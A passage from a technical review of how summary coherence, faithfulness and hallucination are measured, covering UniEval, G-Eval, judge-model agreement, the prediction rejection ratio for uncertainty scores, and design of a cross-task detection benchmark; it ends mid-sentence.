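Researchers can correlate a metric's scores with human ratings using either system averages or individual summaries. Fabbri and colleagues used system averages. ROUGE-3, which counts shared three-word sequences, had a τ of 0.71 with the experts' faithfulness ratings but only 0.22 with their coherence ratings. The average length of the passages a system copied from the article had a τ of 0.65 with faithfulness and 0.16 with coherence. The tests of UniEval and G-Eval are harder because they rank the summaries of each article separately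 and then average the correlations.

### How UniEval asks about each quality

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, wanted one model that could score several qualities. Their method, UniEval, fine-tunes the language model T5 to answer yes-or-no questions. For coherence, the question is "Is this a coherent summary to the document?", and the model receives the article along with the summary. The score is:

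score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

Human ratings are expensive, so Zhong and colleagues made their own training data from existing summaries. They produced 30,000 examples for each quality and damaged half of them:

- For coherence, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary.
- For relevance, they replaced several sentences in the same way.
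- For faithfulness, they changed a name or number, swapped a word for its opposite or cut part of a sentence.
- For fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a run of words.

The coherence examples are not ideal. A sentence from another article's summary is usually unsupported as well as out of place, so the model could learn to detect it by checking the article. None of the examples has its own sentences in the wrong order, as the jumbled Moon summary does. It is also doubtful that the undamaged examples are coherent enough, because they probably came from CNN/DailyMail, and SummEval's experts rated similar summaries 3.26 for coherence.

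Zhong and colleagues also trained versions of UniEval on one quality each and evaluated them on the others. This directly tests whether a faithfulness detector can also score coherence. The table shows Spearman correlations with SummEval's human ratings.

| Training data | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence only | 0.546 | 0.337 |
| Faithfulness only | 0.176 | 0.472 |
| Relevance only | 0.543 | 0.324 |
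| All four at once | 0.495 | 0.435 |
| All four, one after another | 0.575 | 0.446 |

The version trained on faithfulness was about as good at judging coherence as ROUGE-2 (0.184), which counts shared word pairs. The version trained on relevance matched the one trained on coherence, probably because both learned from text damaged in the same way.

The pattern was similar in dialogue. A version trained to judge whether a reply uses the supplied facts had a correlation of 0.117 with coherence ratings, compared with 0.607 for a version trained on coherence.

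Judging the two qualities also seems to require different skills. Before its main training, UniEval is trained on other tasks, including entailment and deciding whether a sentence opens a news article. Leaving out entailment lowered the faithfulness version's correlation from 0.472 to 0.417 and the coherence version's from 0.546 to 0.532. Leaving out the opening-sentence task lowered the coherence version's correlation more, to 0.498, while the faithfulness version's fell to 0.462.

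UniEval's final version is trained on the four qualities one at a time, with some earlier examples mixed in so that it doesn't get worse at scoring the qualities it has already covered. Researchers have since used its scores to evaluate methods that measure a model's uncertainty.

### How G-Eval averages a judge's ratings

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, replaced the trained model with a prompted one:

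1. The prompt describes the task and defines one quality, in SummEval's words.
2. The judge model writes a list of evaluation steps, which become part of the prompt.
3. The judge reads the article and the summary and gives a rating from 1 to 5.
4. A program averages the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.

score = Σ p(s) × s

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, G-Eval's score is the weighted average, 1.5 + 1.6 + 0.5 = 3.6. Without the averaging, many summaries would tie at 3. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available at the time, so G-Eval estimated them from 20 sampled ratings.

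These are the Spearman correlations with SummEval's human ratings:

| Method | Coherence | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.128 | 0.115 |
| BERTScore | 0.284 | 0.110 |
| UniEval | 0.575 | 0.446 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.440 | 0.386 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.582 | 0.507 |

The models are old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. Most of G-Eval's success came from GPT-4 itself. Removing the evaluation steps lowered its coherence correlation only to 0.564, and removing the averaging lowered it to 0.560.

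UniEval and G-Eval both did better on coherence than on faithfulness, although experts agree more about faithfulness. This is probably because SummEval's summaries differ little in faithfulness. Of the 1,280 summaries that Haldar and colleagues used for training, 90% had a median expert rating of 4 or 5 for faithfulness, but only 49% did for coherence. When nearly every summary is good, small disagreements can change the ranking. In an extreme case from *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), GPT-4 gave every summary from one system the top rating for faithfulness, so no correlation could be calculated for that system.

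### Judge models in 2025 and 2026

Haldar and colleagues applied G-Eval's procedure to two newer judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B, and rounded the scores to whole ratings. The table shows the alpha between each judge's ratings and the experts' median on all 1,600 summaries. The last row shows the average alpha between one expert and the other two.

| | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
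| Gemma 3 | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.38 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.56 | 0.55 | −0.19 |
| One expert | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The judges came close to an expert on coherence but not on faithfulness. On fluency, their alpha scores were negative, but their ratings still had a Kendall correlation of 0.25 to 0.30 with the experts', so they didn't rank the summaries backwards. Unlike a rank correlation, alpha penalises a judge for using the scale differently. The judges gave much lower fluency ratings than the experts, whose median was 5 for 86% of the summaries.

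The judges' activations contained information about coherence that their ratings lacked. Haldar and colleagues trained simple probes on a few dozen sparse-autoencoder features, using the experts' ratings as labels. On 320 test summaries, agreement on coherence rose from 0.50 to 0.68 for Gemma and from 0.59 to 0.68 for Qwen. Classifiers trained only on the judges' rating probabilities did worse, so the probes had learned more than the experts' use of the scale. But the training and test summaries came from the same articles and systems, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

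A judge's coherence ratings also depend on the wording of the prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) compared the ratings that 25 judges gave before and after a rewording. The median judge repeated its exact coherence rating 76% of the time, and the least stable judge did so 56% of the time. Most changes were small, but they could matter to an operator who rejects every summary rated below 4. For 14 of the 16 judges with complete results, rewording had a larger effect on coherence than on any other task.

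Coherence seems harder to rate in long texts, both for model judges and for people. In *Agenda-based Narrative Extraction* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.1 rated sequences of full news articles joined end to end. Their coherence ratings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.50, compared with 0.93 for their ratings of how well a sequence supported a given agenda. In *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026), people rated ten books written by language models, based on five passages from each. Inter-rater agreement (alpha) was 0.17 across all the qualities rated, including coherence, although 70% of ratings were within one point of each other.

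Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, compared three ways for a judge to assess novels, using a collection of 600 with an average length of 121,000 tokens:

- It rates each chapter, with a summary of the earlier ones to hand, and a program averages the ratings.
- It updates a single review after every chapter.
- It rates a summary of the whole book, along with a few excerpts.

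The first and third methods worked best. Commercial models' ratings varied between runs even at a temperature of 0, so Yang and Jin averaged the ratings from five runs. They compared the results with readers' average ratings on Goodreads, which reflect much more than coherence. The third method seems particularly risky for coherence, because a summary may leave out a contradiction that a reader would notice.

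A judge that ranks systems well may still work poorly for filtering individual texts. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that judges correlate highly with human evaluations when comparing story-writing systems, but only moderately to weakly when evaluating individual stories.

### When one rating affects another

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the *halo effect* as the influence of an overall impression on ratings of separate qualities. Fabbri and colleagues suspected that it affected their crowd workers' ratings. Experts gave one faithful summary, which ended a sentence with "camera camera camera", 5.0 for faithfulness and 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8, apparently lowering its faithfulness score because of the repetition.

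Haldar and colleagues looked for this effect by calculating alpha between one source's ratings of two different qualities. A high alpha means the source gives both qualities similar ratings.

| | Average of the six pairs | Individual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.45 | all between 0.36 and 0.57 |
| Experts | 0.05 | coherence and relevance 0.52; faithfulness and fluency 0.43; the rest −0.20 to −0.15 |
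| Gemma 3 | 0.10 | highest for coherence and fluency, 0.53; lowest for faithfulness and fluency, −0.42 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.06 | faithfulness with the others −0.30 to 0.04; the rest 0.23 to 0.28 |

Neither judge gave the same grade all four times, as the crowd nearly did. But Gemma's coherence ratings were close to its fluency ratings, unlike the experts'.

Alpha is not ideal for this purpose, because it also falls when one quality gets higher ratings than another. The experts rated most summaries near 5 for faithfulness and lower for coherence, so alpha would be low even if the same summaries tended to do well on both. The averages that Fabbri and colleagues published for 17 systems show some sign of this, as Kendall's τ between coherence and faithfulness works out at 0.26, a weak positive relationship. Low alphas are therefore only modest evidence that a judge separates the qualities, and rank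 correlations between its ratings for each quality would be more informative.

A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect either, since good writers tend to do several things well. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essay scoring and measures the correlation that remains after allowing for real differences between essays. On one set of essays, this was 0.19 for the median judge, and 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On another set, it was 0.37 for the median judge, and 0.53 and 0.59 for the human raters. Most judges showed less of a halo effect than the human raters did, at least on essays.

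Deliberately changing one quality and checking how the other ratings respond gives stronger evidence. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 kinds of targeted change to texts and found that judge models confused the qualities. Testing coherence and faithfulness this way requires summaries that differ in only one of the two.

Some of the confusion may come from the prompt. The steps GPT-4 wrote for G-Eval's coherence prompt include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points, which concerns relevance. Haldar and colleagues kept this step in their own prompt.

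Coherence and faithfulness scores can't substitute for each other, even if a judge separates the two qualities perfectly. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries were more faithful than those of five current models, but several models matched or slightly beat the human summaries on coherence, so choosing the most coherent summary would often have meant choosing a less faithful one.

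### Why sentence-by-sentence checks miss the order

SummaC and AlignScore average the scores of a summary's sentences, so reordering the sentences only changes the order in which the program adds up the scores. The jumbled Moon summary therefore gets exactly the same score as this version:

> Two American astronauts landed on the Moon on Sunday. They also collected rock samples. On Monday they rejoined a third astronaut in orbit.

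UniEval's faithfulness score has the same limitation, because it is also an average over sentences. For coherence, UniEval reads the whole summary at once.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested which metrics respond to order and logic. They took 500 passages of 100 to 400 words and made several damaged versions, along with harmless paraphrases. The table shows how far each metric moved, in multiples of its normal variation between sets of human-written text.

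| | Paraphrased | Sentences shuffled | Contradiction added | Cause and effect reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 perplexity | 1.4 | 7.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| MiniLM sentence embeddings | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CHORD | 6.0 | 358 | 84.3 | 25.6 |

Shuffling sentences leaves the word frequencies unchanged, so the zero in the first row is guaranteed. Perplexity responded to shuffling but not to contradictions. CHORD, the researchers' own metric, uses the internal states of Qwen 3.5 27B as it processes a whole passage, with a prompt that mentions coherence and the order of ideas. It responded more to every kind of damage than to paraphrasing. However, it compares one collection of texts with another, so an operator can't use it to find which summary in a batch is incoherent.

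### Self-contradiction

Detecting self-contradiction overlaps with both hallucination detection and coherence scoring. Two contradictory statements can't both be true, so a contradiction shows that at least one of them is false, even when there is no source to check. A contradiction within a single text is also a failure of coherence.

*Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023) uses the first of these facts. Its method has a model write two alternative sentences at the same point in a text, then prompts a judge to decide whether they contradict each other. The method detects contradictions with an F1 of about 80%, according to the review *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024). Because the sentences are alternatives, the method tests whether samples agree, and the finished text may contain only one of them.

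A detector has to read the sentences of a finished text together to find contradictions between them. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025) tested language models on stories in which an event clashes with something earlier. On average, the models gave a sentence a lower probability after a story it contradicted than after one it fitted. This drop is probably easier to detect in one chosen sentence than in the perplexity of whole passages, where Liu, Zhu and colleagues saw no response to contradictions.

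If a source doesn't contradict itself, a summary that does must contain at least one unsupported claim. But a summary can be unfaithful without contradicting itself, like the ten-hour Moon summary, or incoherent without contradicting itself, like the jumbled one. A detector that checks only for self-contradictions would miss both.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) uses "coherence" differently, to mean whether a model's answers to the same question are compatible. Claude Opus 4.8 sorts 20 answers into groups whose members could all be true together, and a program calculates the entropy of the groups. The ten faithful Moon summaries that chose different facts had the maximum semantic entropy, but they are all compatible, so this method would put them in one group with an entropy of 0. Ten summaries that repeat the same misreading would also score 0.

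## Whether uncertainty scores predict poor summaries

UniEval and G-Eval rate a summary from its text, while uncertainty scores such as semantic entropy measure only how unsure the model was when it generated the summary. If uncertainty scores also predicted incoherence, an operator could use one score to detect both hallucination and incoherence. The most direct test is in *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which compared 14 uncertainty methods with 31 automatic measures of summary quality.

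The 31 measures cover relevance, faithfulness, coherence, fluency and overall quality. Five of them concern coherence: UniEval's score and four versions of a rating by GPT-3.5. The summaries came from GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and BART, a smaller and older model, on three datasets:

- AESLC has 1,906 test emails, and the model writes a subject line for each.
- XSum has 11,334 test articles from the BBC, with one-sentence summaries.
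- TofuEval has summaries of interviews and council meetings in which people have marked the errors.

He and colleagues ran nine of the methods on BART, six on Llama 2 and four on GPT-3.5, whose internal states and token probabilities they didn't use. Four of the 14 methods matter most here:

- *Sequence probability* multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the summary. A low result means high uncertainty.
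- *P(True)* shows the model its own summary and asks whether it is true. The less probability the model gives to "True", the higher the uncertainty.
- *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far the model's internal states are from those it had on 1,000 training examples.
- *Lexical similarity* measures how many words several sampled summaries share.

### How the prediction rejection ratio works

AUROC needs a label of good or bad for every summary, but most quality measures give a graded score. Researchers can set a cut-off, but Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, point out that these choices have been quite arbitrary. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) needs no cut-off. He and colleagues define it in five steps:

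1. Rescale the quality scores so that the worst summary gets 0 and the best gets 1. A summary's *risk* is 1 minus this score.
2. Put the summaries in order, from the least uncertain to the most uncertain.
3. Add up the risks in that order, noting the running total after each summary.
4. Average the running totals to get R. It is low if the good summaries come first.
5. Compare R with its value for a random order and for a perfect one.

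PRR = (R_method − R_random) / (R_perfect − R_random)

The paper's example has four summaries, which the method puts in an order with risks of 0, 1, 0.44 and 0.53.

| Order | Risks | Running totals | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's | 0, 1, 0.44, 0.53 | 0, 1, 1.44, 1.97 | 1.10 |
| Perfect | 0, 0.44, 0.53, 1 | 0, 0.44, 0.97, 1.97 | 0.845 |
| Random, on average | 0.49 each | 0.49, 0.99, 1.48, 1.97 | 1.23 |
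| Worst possible | 1, 0.53, 0.44, 0 | 1, 1.53, 1.97, 1.97 | 1.62 |

The method's PRR is therefore 0.33, a third of the way from random to perfect. (The paper's figure prints an R of 1.47 because it divides the sum of the running totals by three instead of four.)

A negative PRR means that the method tends to assign higher uncertainty to good summaries than to bad ones. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) calls such scores "perverse". An operator who discarded the most uncertain summaries would do worse than one who discarded summaries at random. A strongly negative PRR is still informative, because reversing the ranking would make it positive, but the operator would need quality ratings to know to do this.

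With this formula, reversing an order only changes the sign of the PRR, so no score can be lower than −1. But He and colleagues report a score of −1.10, so their results probably come from a slightly different calculation. Vashurin and colleagues use the *average* quality of the summaries kept at each step instead of a running total. On the four summaries above, that version gives 0.53 for the method's order and −1.01 for the worst order. With ten summaries of which only one is bad, the worst order scores −2.1. The sizes of negative scores are therefore hard to compare, although their sign means the same thing in both versions.

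### One quality, opposite results

The table shows the PRR of two methods on Llama 2's summaries for each of the five coherence measures. GPT-3.5 compared each summary with a human-written reference, the source text or both, and in one version its prompt didn't define coherence.

| Coherence measure | AESLC: sequence probability | AESLC: P(True) | XSum: sequence probability | XSum: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
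| UniEval | 0.18 | −0.76 | 0.72 | −1.10 |
| GPT-3.5 with the reference, no definition | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| GPT-3.5 with the reference | −0.30 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| GPT-3.5 with the source | −0.02 | −0.23 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 with both | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

On XSum, sequence probability appears to predict coherence very well when UniEval rates the summaries, but not at all when GPT-3.5 does. On AESLC, the same change of rater takes it from slightly useful to harmful. Mahalanobis distance was the only one of the six methods with a positive score on all five measures for AESLC, but on XSum all four of its scores against GPT-3.5's ratings were negative.

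This can happen because PRR depends on the quality ratings as much as on the detector. If a second coherence measure ranked the four summaries in the example in reverse order, their risks would become 1, 0, 0.56 and 0.47. The PRR would change from 0.33 to −0.33, although the detector's scores would be the same.

There are good reasons for the measures to disagree. When GPT-3.5 compares a summary with a reference, it may give a low score to a well-written summary that includes different facts, as valid summaries often do. This comparison tests resemblance to the reference more than coherence. UniEval was trained to judge coherence on summaries with one sentence replaced, but a subject line or a one-sentence summary has no other sentences to fit with, so it is unclear what a coherence score means for either dataset.

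UniEval's ratings may reflect general quality instead. On XSum, sequence probability also had positive scores against UniEval's ratings for relevance (0.45), faithfulness (0.57) and fluency (0.37). This could be because Llama 2 sometimes produced garbled or rambling text, which would have a low probability and low ratings for everything. Detecting such text is useful but much easier than detecting a summary with its sentences in the wrong order.

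The results for faithfulness depend on the measure too. Against SummaC, sequence probability's score on XSum was −0.07, compared with the 0.57 against UniEval.

P(True) is meant to measure truth, so there was little reason to expect it to predict coherence, but it is still surprising that it did so much worse than random against UniEval. The choice of model may partly explain this. Vashurin and colleagues found that P(True) was usually no better than random on question answering with models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, and they note that earlier research had success with it on models of 70 billion or more. But size can't fully explain the result. Nguyen and colleagues tested P(True) with the even smaller Phi-3-mini on AESLC and XSum, and its average PRR was 0.24 when they measured quality by word overlap with a reference and 0.52 when they used BERTScore.

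He and colleagues conclude that the choice of quality measure can change which uncertainty method seems best. In their most extreme example, ROUGE-L and GPT-3.5's overall rating rank the methods in exactly opposite order (a correlation of −1) for GPT-3.5's summaries of XSum articles. This example is weaker than it sounds because it includes only four methods, three of which are almost tied, with scores of −0.098, −0.102 and −0.104 against the overall rating. The team also ran each experiment only once, for lack of money and computing time, so small differences may not repeat. The gap between 0.72 and −0.05 is far too large to dismiss for that reason, though it comes from a model several generations old.

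### What people marked in TofuEval

Human labels could show which automatic measures are reliable. In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) collected such labels for summaries of 50 broadcast interviews and 50 city council meetings, each 800 to 1,200 words long. A language model picked three topics in each dialogue, and five models each wrote a short summary on every topic. After removing outputs that weren't summaries, the team had 1,479 summaries with 3,966 sentences. Professional linguists judged whether the dialogue supported each sentence, and they explained every error.

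The models made more errors on topics that the dialogue barely mentioned. On average, 27.8% of the sentences in summaries of these topics were unfaithful, compared with 14 to 18% for main topics. The dataset was also hard for detectors that had worked on news. Except for GPT-4, the judge models that Tang and colleagues tested did worse than smaller, specialised faithfulness checkers.

TofuEval's labels record seven types of unfaithful content, such as unsupported information, contradictions and opinions presented as facts. But the linguists didn't rate coherence, because Tang and colleagues thought language models generally do well at it. The labels therefore can't show whether UniEval or GPT-3.5 judges coherence better.

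He and colleagues used 100 dialogues with GPT-3.5 summaries. For each type of error, they scored a summary by the share of its words that were free of that error, and used these scores to calculate the PRR. They tested the four methods that need only sampled text: lexical similarity, the number of different meanings among the samples, and two scores based on a graph of how similar the samples are. The table shows three of the seven error types and the average over all seven.

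| PRR against human labels | Unsupported information | Opinion as fact | Contradiction | Average of seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.21 |
| Number of groups | 0.19 | −0.18 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Graph: eccentricity | 0.16 | −0.71 | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| Graph: sum of eigenvalues | 0.29 | −1.12 | −0.17 | −0.18 |

Only lexical similarity beat random ordering on average. Of the 28 scores for individual error types, 15 were positive, about as many as expected from guessing. But all four methods had positive scores for unsupported information, which makes sense if invented details change from one sample to the next.

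These scores are very uncertain because GPT-3.5 made few errors. Tang and colleagues found errors in 11% to 27% of its summaries, depending on the kind of dialogue and topic. At that rate, perhaps 20 of 100 summaries would contain errors, divided among seven types. Ranking one or two summaries differently could then change a score a lot, which might explain why two similar graph methods got such extreme results on opinions.

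The automatic measures did no better against the human labels. He and colleagues tested 15 of them as detectors, and all had a negative average PRR, from −0.05 to −0.26. UniEval's faithfulness score reached −0.66 on unsupported information, which is what it should detect. The small number of errors makes this result uncertain too, but it doesn't support treating the automatic measures as the truth in the larger experiments. They argue that the measures are still useful for choosing a method, because lexical similarity came first with both human and automatic ratings. With four methods, that would happen by chance one time in four.

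The coherence measures also gave opposite results on TofuEval, where most summaries have more than one sentence. Lexical similarity had a PRR of −0.30 against UniEval's coherence score and 0.33 against GPT-3.5's. On XSum, with summaries from the same model, the signs were reversed, with 0.41 against UniEval's score and −0.09 against GPT-3.5's.

### Later studies of uncertainty in summarisation

Vashurin and colleagues provide the best comparison, since their benchmark also includes XSum. They tested two newer models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and measured quality with ROUGE-L and AlignScore. Most methods based on token probabilities had a PRR near or below zero, and methods that compare samples did best. This is almost the reverse of what He and colleagues' UniEval ratings suggest, which fits their finding that results depend on the quality measure. One method that compares a word's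 probability with and without the article scored far higher than all others under ROUGE-L, but not under AlignScore.

Results from the same benchmark challenge the view that sampling works badly on long outputs. Across all its tasks, the PRR of sequence probability fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those over 210 characters. A method that uses an entailment model to compare samples scored 0.64 and 0.63 for the same two ranges. However, each range combines tasks, and the longer outputs include translations and mathematics solutions as well as summaries, so a method could gain simply because its scores differ between tasks.

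Since then, researchers have often measured the quality of summaries by using AlignScore to compare them with the source. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) and *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) both do this. They also calculate PRR only up to the point where half the outputs have been discarded, because few operators would discard more, so their scores aren't directly comparable with scores for the full range. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) addresses another problem, that uncertainty scores tend to depend on the length of the output, and includes summarisation among its tests.

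*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) helps explain why sampling can mislead. It separates the variation within one model's samples from the disagreement between different models. A useful uncertainty score should correlate negatively with quality. On XSum, variation within one model correlated positively with ROUGE, so summaries tended to score higher for articles that produced more varied samples. Disagreement between models had a correlation of −0.21, which is weak but makes it the better warning of a poor summary. ROUGE is a poor measure of quality, but one would expect this pattern if a model's samples vary mainly because there are many good ways to summarise an article.

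Other recent results are more encouraging. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.807 for an adjusted form of semantic entropy on SamSum, a set of short conversations with summaries. That is as good as many results on question answering. At a recall of 95%, though, the false-positive rate was 0.447, so catching nearly every poor summary would mean also flagging almost half of the good ones. Using AUROC also reintroduces the need for a cut-off between good and poor summaries. *Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) reports that its method clearly outperformed the baselines on XSum and two question-answering datasets, using eight extra samples per prompt. Because the method combines sampling with the model's assessment of its own answers, this result suggests that self-assessment may be more useful than the results for P(True) imply.

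The later studies therefore support He and colleagues' warning about quality measures, but not a general claim that uncertainty scores fail on summaries. They also depend heavily on AlignScore, which has problems too. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (2026) found that AlignScore varied more than BERTScore when models summarised the same document several times, and takes this as a reason to trust BERTScore more. But the summaries may really have differed in faithfulness without BERTScore detecting it. Neither score can settle the question about coherence, because AlignScore checks each sentence separately against the source and BERTScore measures similarity to another text.

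## What one evaluation for all these uses would need

The studies covered so far used different evidence, labels and tests, so their scores can't be ranked together. *OpenHalDet* comes closest to a direct comparison on summaries. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on XSum summaries by four Llama and Qwen models, and the best AUROC for each model was between 0.67 and 0.70. On question answering, averaged over several datasets, the best was between 0.78 and 0.82.

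The table lists *OpenHalDet* alongside the methods and tests from earlier sections. The fifth column shows what each study kept fixed when the task changed, which is what "one method" meant in that study.

| Case | Evidence | Property measured | Label source | Kept fixed across tasks | Result on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy | Other samples | Sample agreement | People for biographies, GPT-4 for questions | The procedure | AUROC 0.59–0.70 (SelfCheckGPT with entailment) and 0.52–0.56 (semantic entropy), both in *OpenHalDet* |
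| Faujdar and Kadvani's entailment model on HaluEval | Source text | Mostly faithfulness | Instructions to ChatGPT | Weights | AUROC 0.57, or 0.68 with the article in chunks |
| ReDeEP on RAGTruth | Internal states | Faithfulness | People | Settings chosen on all three tasks together | AUROC 0.53–0.58 |
| The 16 detectors in *OpenHalDet* | Samples, probabilities or internal states | Agreement with a reference | GPT-4o-mini | Training recipe | AUROC 0.50–0.70 |
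| Xu and colleagues' HAD (yes-or-no version) | Source text and the model's own knowledge | Eleven kinds of error, including incoherence | Errors planted by GPT-4o | Weights and decision rule | Accuracy 85% on HaluEval, balanced accuracy 58% on FaithBench |
| Valjakka and colleagues' judge models | Reference answer | Faithfulness or factual correctness, depending on the prompt | People | Judge and prompt | Not tested |
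| UniEval and G-Eval | Source text and summary | Coherence and three other qualities, scored separately | Expert ratings | Model, with a new question for each quality | Correlation with coherence ratings 0.58 for each |
| He and colleagues' uncertainty scores | Samples, probabilities or internal states | The model's uncertainty | 31 automatic measures | The formula for each score | Sequence probability against coherence on XSum: 0.72 or about 0, depending on the measure |

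Detectors usually do worse on summaries than on short answers, and the exceptions tend to involve planted errors or summaries attached to the wrong article. The source of the labels also greatly affects the results in nearly every row. But the rows differ in the property they measure and in what they keep fixed, so 0.68 in one row can't be compared with 0.58 in another. HAD is the only detector in the table whose weights and decision rule both stayed the same on every task.

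### A stated property for each task

An evaluation that covers several tasks first needs a definition of what counts as an error in each. When Xu and colleagues built HAD's training data, they sorted tasks into four groups, by whether the output should expand on, restate, condense or continue the input, and decided which kinds of error could occur in each group. For example, unsupported information counts as an error in a summary but not in a task that asks for new information.

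*OpenHalDet* shows the difficulty of using one labelling rule for every task. GPT-4o-mini labelled all 17 datasets by comparing each response with reference answers, so a faithful summary that picks out different facts from the reference could count as hallucinated. The benchmark also includes two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, where running the supplied test cases would show more directly whether the code works.

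The evaluation also needs an explicit rule for refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counted refusals as hallucinations, Valjakka and colleagues counted them as sound, and Li and colleagues left them out of the test. A model that often declines to answer could get three quite different hallucination rates from the same outputs.

People need to label only some of the outputs. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking an automatic label source against a small set of human labels before relying on it, and they stress that the human labellers must apply the same criterion the benchmark is supposed to measure. If a judge model agrees with people on 90% of 200 randomly chosen outputs, the 95% interval is about 86% to 94%. The check should be repeated for each task and should include planted errors, since these can be faulty, as in HaluEval's example about the chameleon.

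### Baselines, score direction and cost

Results need to be separate for each task, since a detector can get a good pooled score just by recognising the task. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* defends mixing its test datasets as equivalent to averaging over them, but this isn't true of AUROC, which compares every hallucinated output with every sound one, including those from other datasets. With five datasets of equal size, each half hallucinated, four fifths of these comparisons are between outputs from different datasets.

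Baselines should include rules that exploit shortcuts in the data. *HalluScan* has three baselines: random scores, flagging everything and always choosing the more common label. They help in interpreting accuracy and F1, but all three have an expected AUROC of 0.5, so they can't reveal a shortcut. A rule that used only the task scored 0.71 on RAGTruth, and answer length scored 0.93 on one dataset labelled with ROUGE. Within a single task, the task-only rule falls to 0.5 because the task never varies, but length is still a strong baseline. Trained detectors that compare a text with its source should also be compared with a version trained without the source.

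Researchers should decide whether a high or low score indicates hallucination before they look at the test labels, because otherwise a detector that ranks outputs backwards looks useful. *OpenHalDet* reports more than 500 task-level AUROCs in its main results. Dozens are close to 0.50 but none is below it, which suggests that the direction of the scores wasn't always fixed in advance.

Researchers can also read a detector's scores in the wrong direction by accident. Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of 36.3% for SelfCheckGPT on HaluEval's questions, well below guessing. According to their appendix, they treated scores *below* 0.5 as signs of hallucination, whereas SelfCheckGPT normally gives hallucinations high scores. If they used the normal scores, reversing the rule would raise the accuracy to 63.7%. It would make almost no difference on summaries, where the reported accuracy was 49.7%.

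The time measured for a detector should include every step needed to produce a score. Li and colleagues measure how long it takes to check a fixed number of outputs on the same hardware, including evidence preparation, any training and the final scoring. This matters for methods such as semantic entropy, whose formula takes almost no time to compute but whose extra samples take a lot of time to generate. On Faujdar and Kadvani's laptop, ROUGE-L scored about 900 outputs a second and the entailment model 3.9. Evaluation also costs money. He and colleagues spent about $1,000 on GPT-3.5, partly to write summaries and partly to rate them.

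### Every training task against every test task

To measure transfer, researchers should train a detector on each task in turn and test every version on every task. With questions, summaries, dialogue and code, this gives a table of 16 scores. The four on the diagonal, where the training and test tasks are the same, show whether the detector works at all. Dubanowska and colleagues published such a table for RAGTruth's three tasks, and its diagonal shows that SAPLMA was weak even on the tasks it was trained on. Methods that need no training also belong in the table if they have settings to choose, as ReDeEP does.

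An average across datasets can hide the most important result. The main results in *Beyond In-Domain Detection* are averages over five test datasets, excluding the one used for training. One version of SpikeScore measures spikes in perplexity and needs no training, so the choice of training dataset shouldn't affect it. Yet with Llama-3.1-8B, its average AUROC was 0.79 when CoQA was left out and 0.68 to 0.72 when any of the other five datasets was left out.

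This method probably does much worse on CoQA than on the other datasets, so removing CoQA from the test raises its average. The average for the trained version of SpikeScore rises similarly, from between 0.75 and 0.80 to 0.86. A reader who saw only the averages might conclude that CoQA is the best dataset to train on. CoQA is one of the datasets closer to summarisation, because its questions are about a supplied passage, so a weakness there would matter.

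### Testing one threshold on every task

Each cell of the table should also give the accuracy at a threshold chosen on the training task. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) has a suitable procedure from a neighbouring field, the detection of AI-written text. It picks one threshold for each detector by maximising balanced accuracy on validation data from a single collection. It then keeps that threshold on every test set, including two from other collections, because an operator often has no labels for new text.

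A third figure, the accuracy at the best threshold for the new task, shows why a detector got worse. Suppose that a detector has the following results, on tests where half the outputs are hallucinated:

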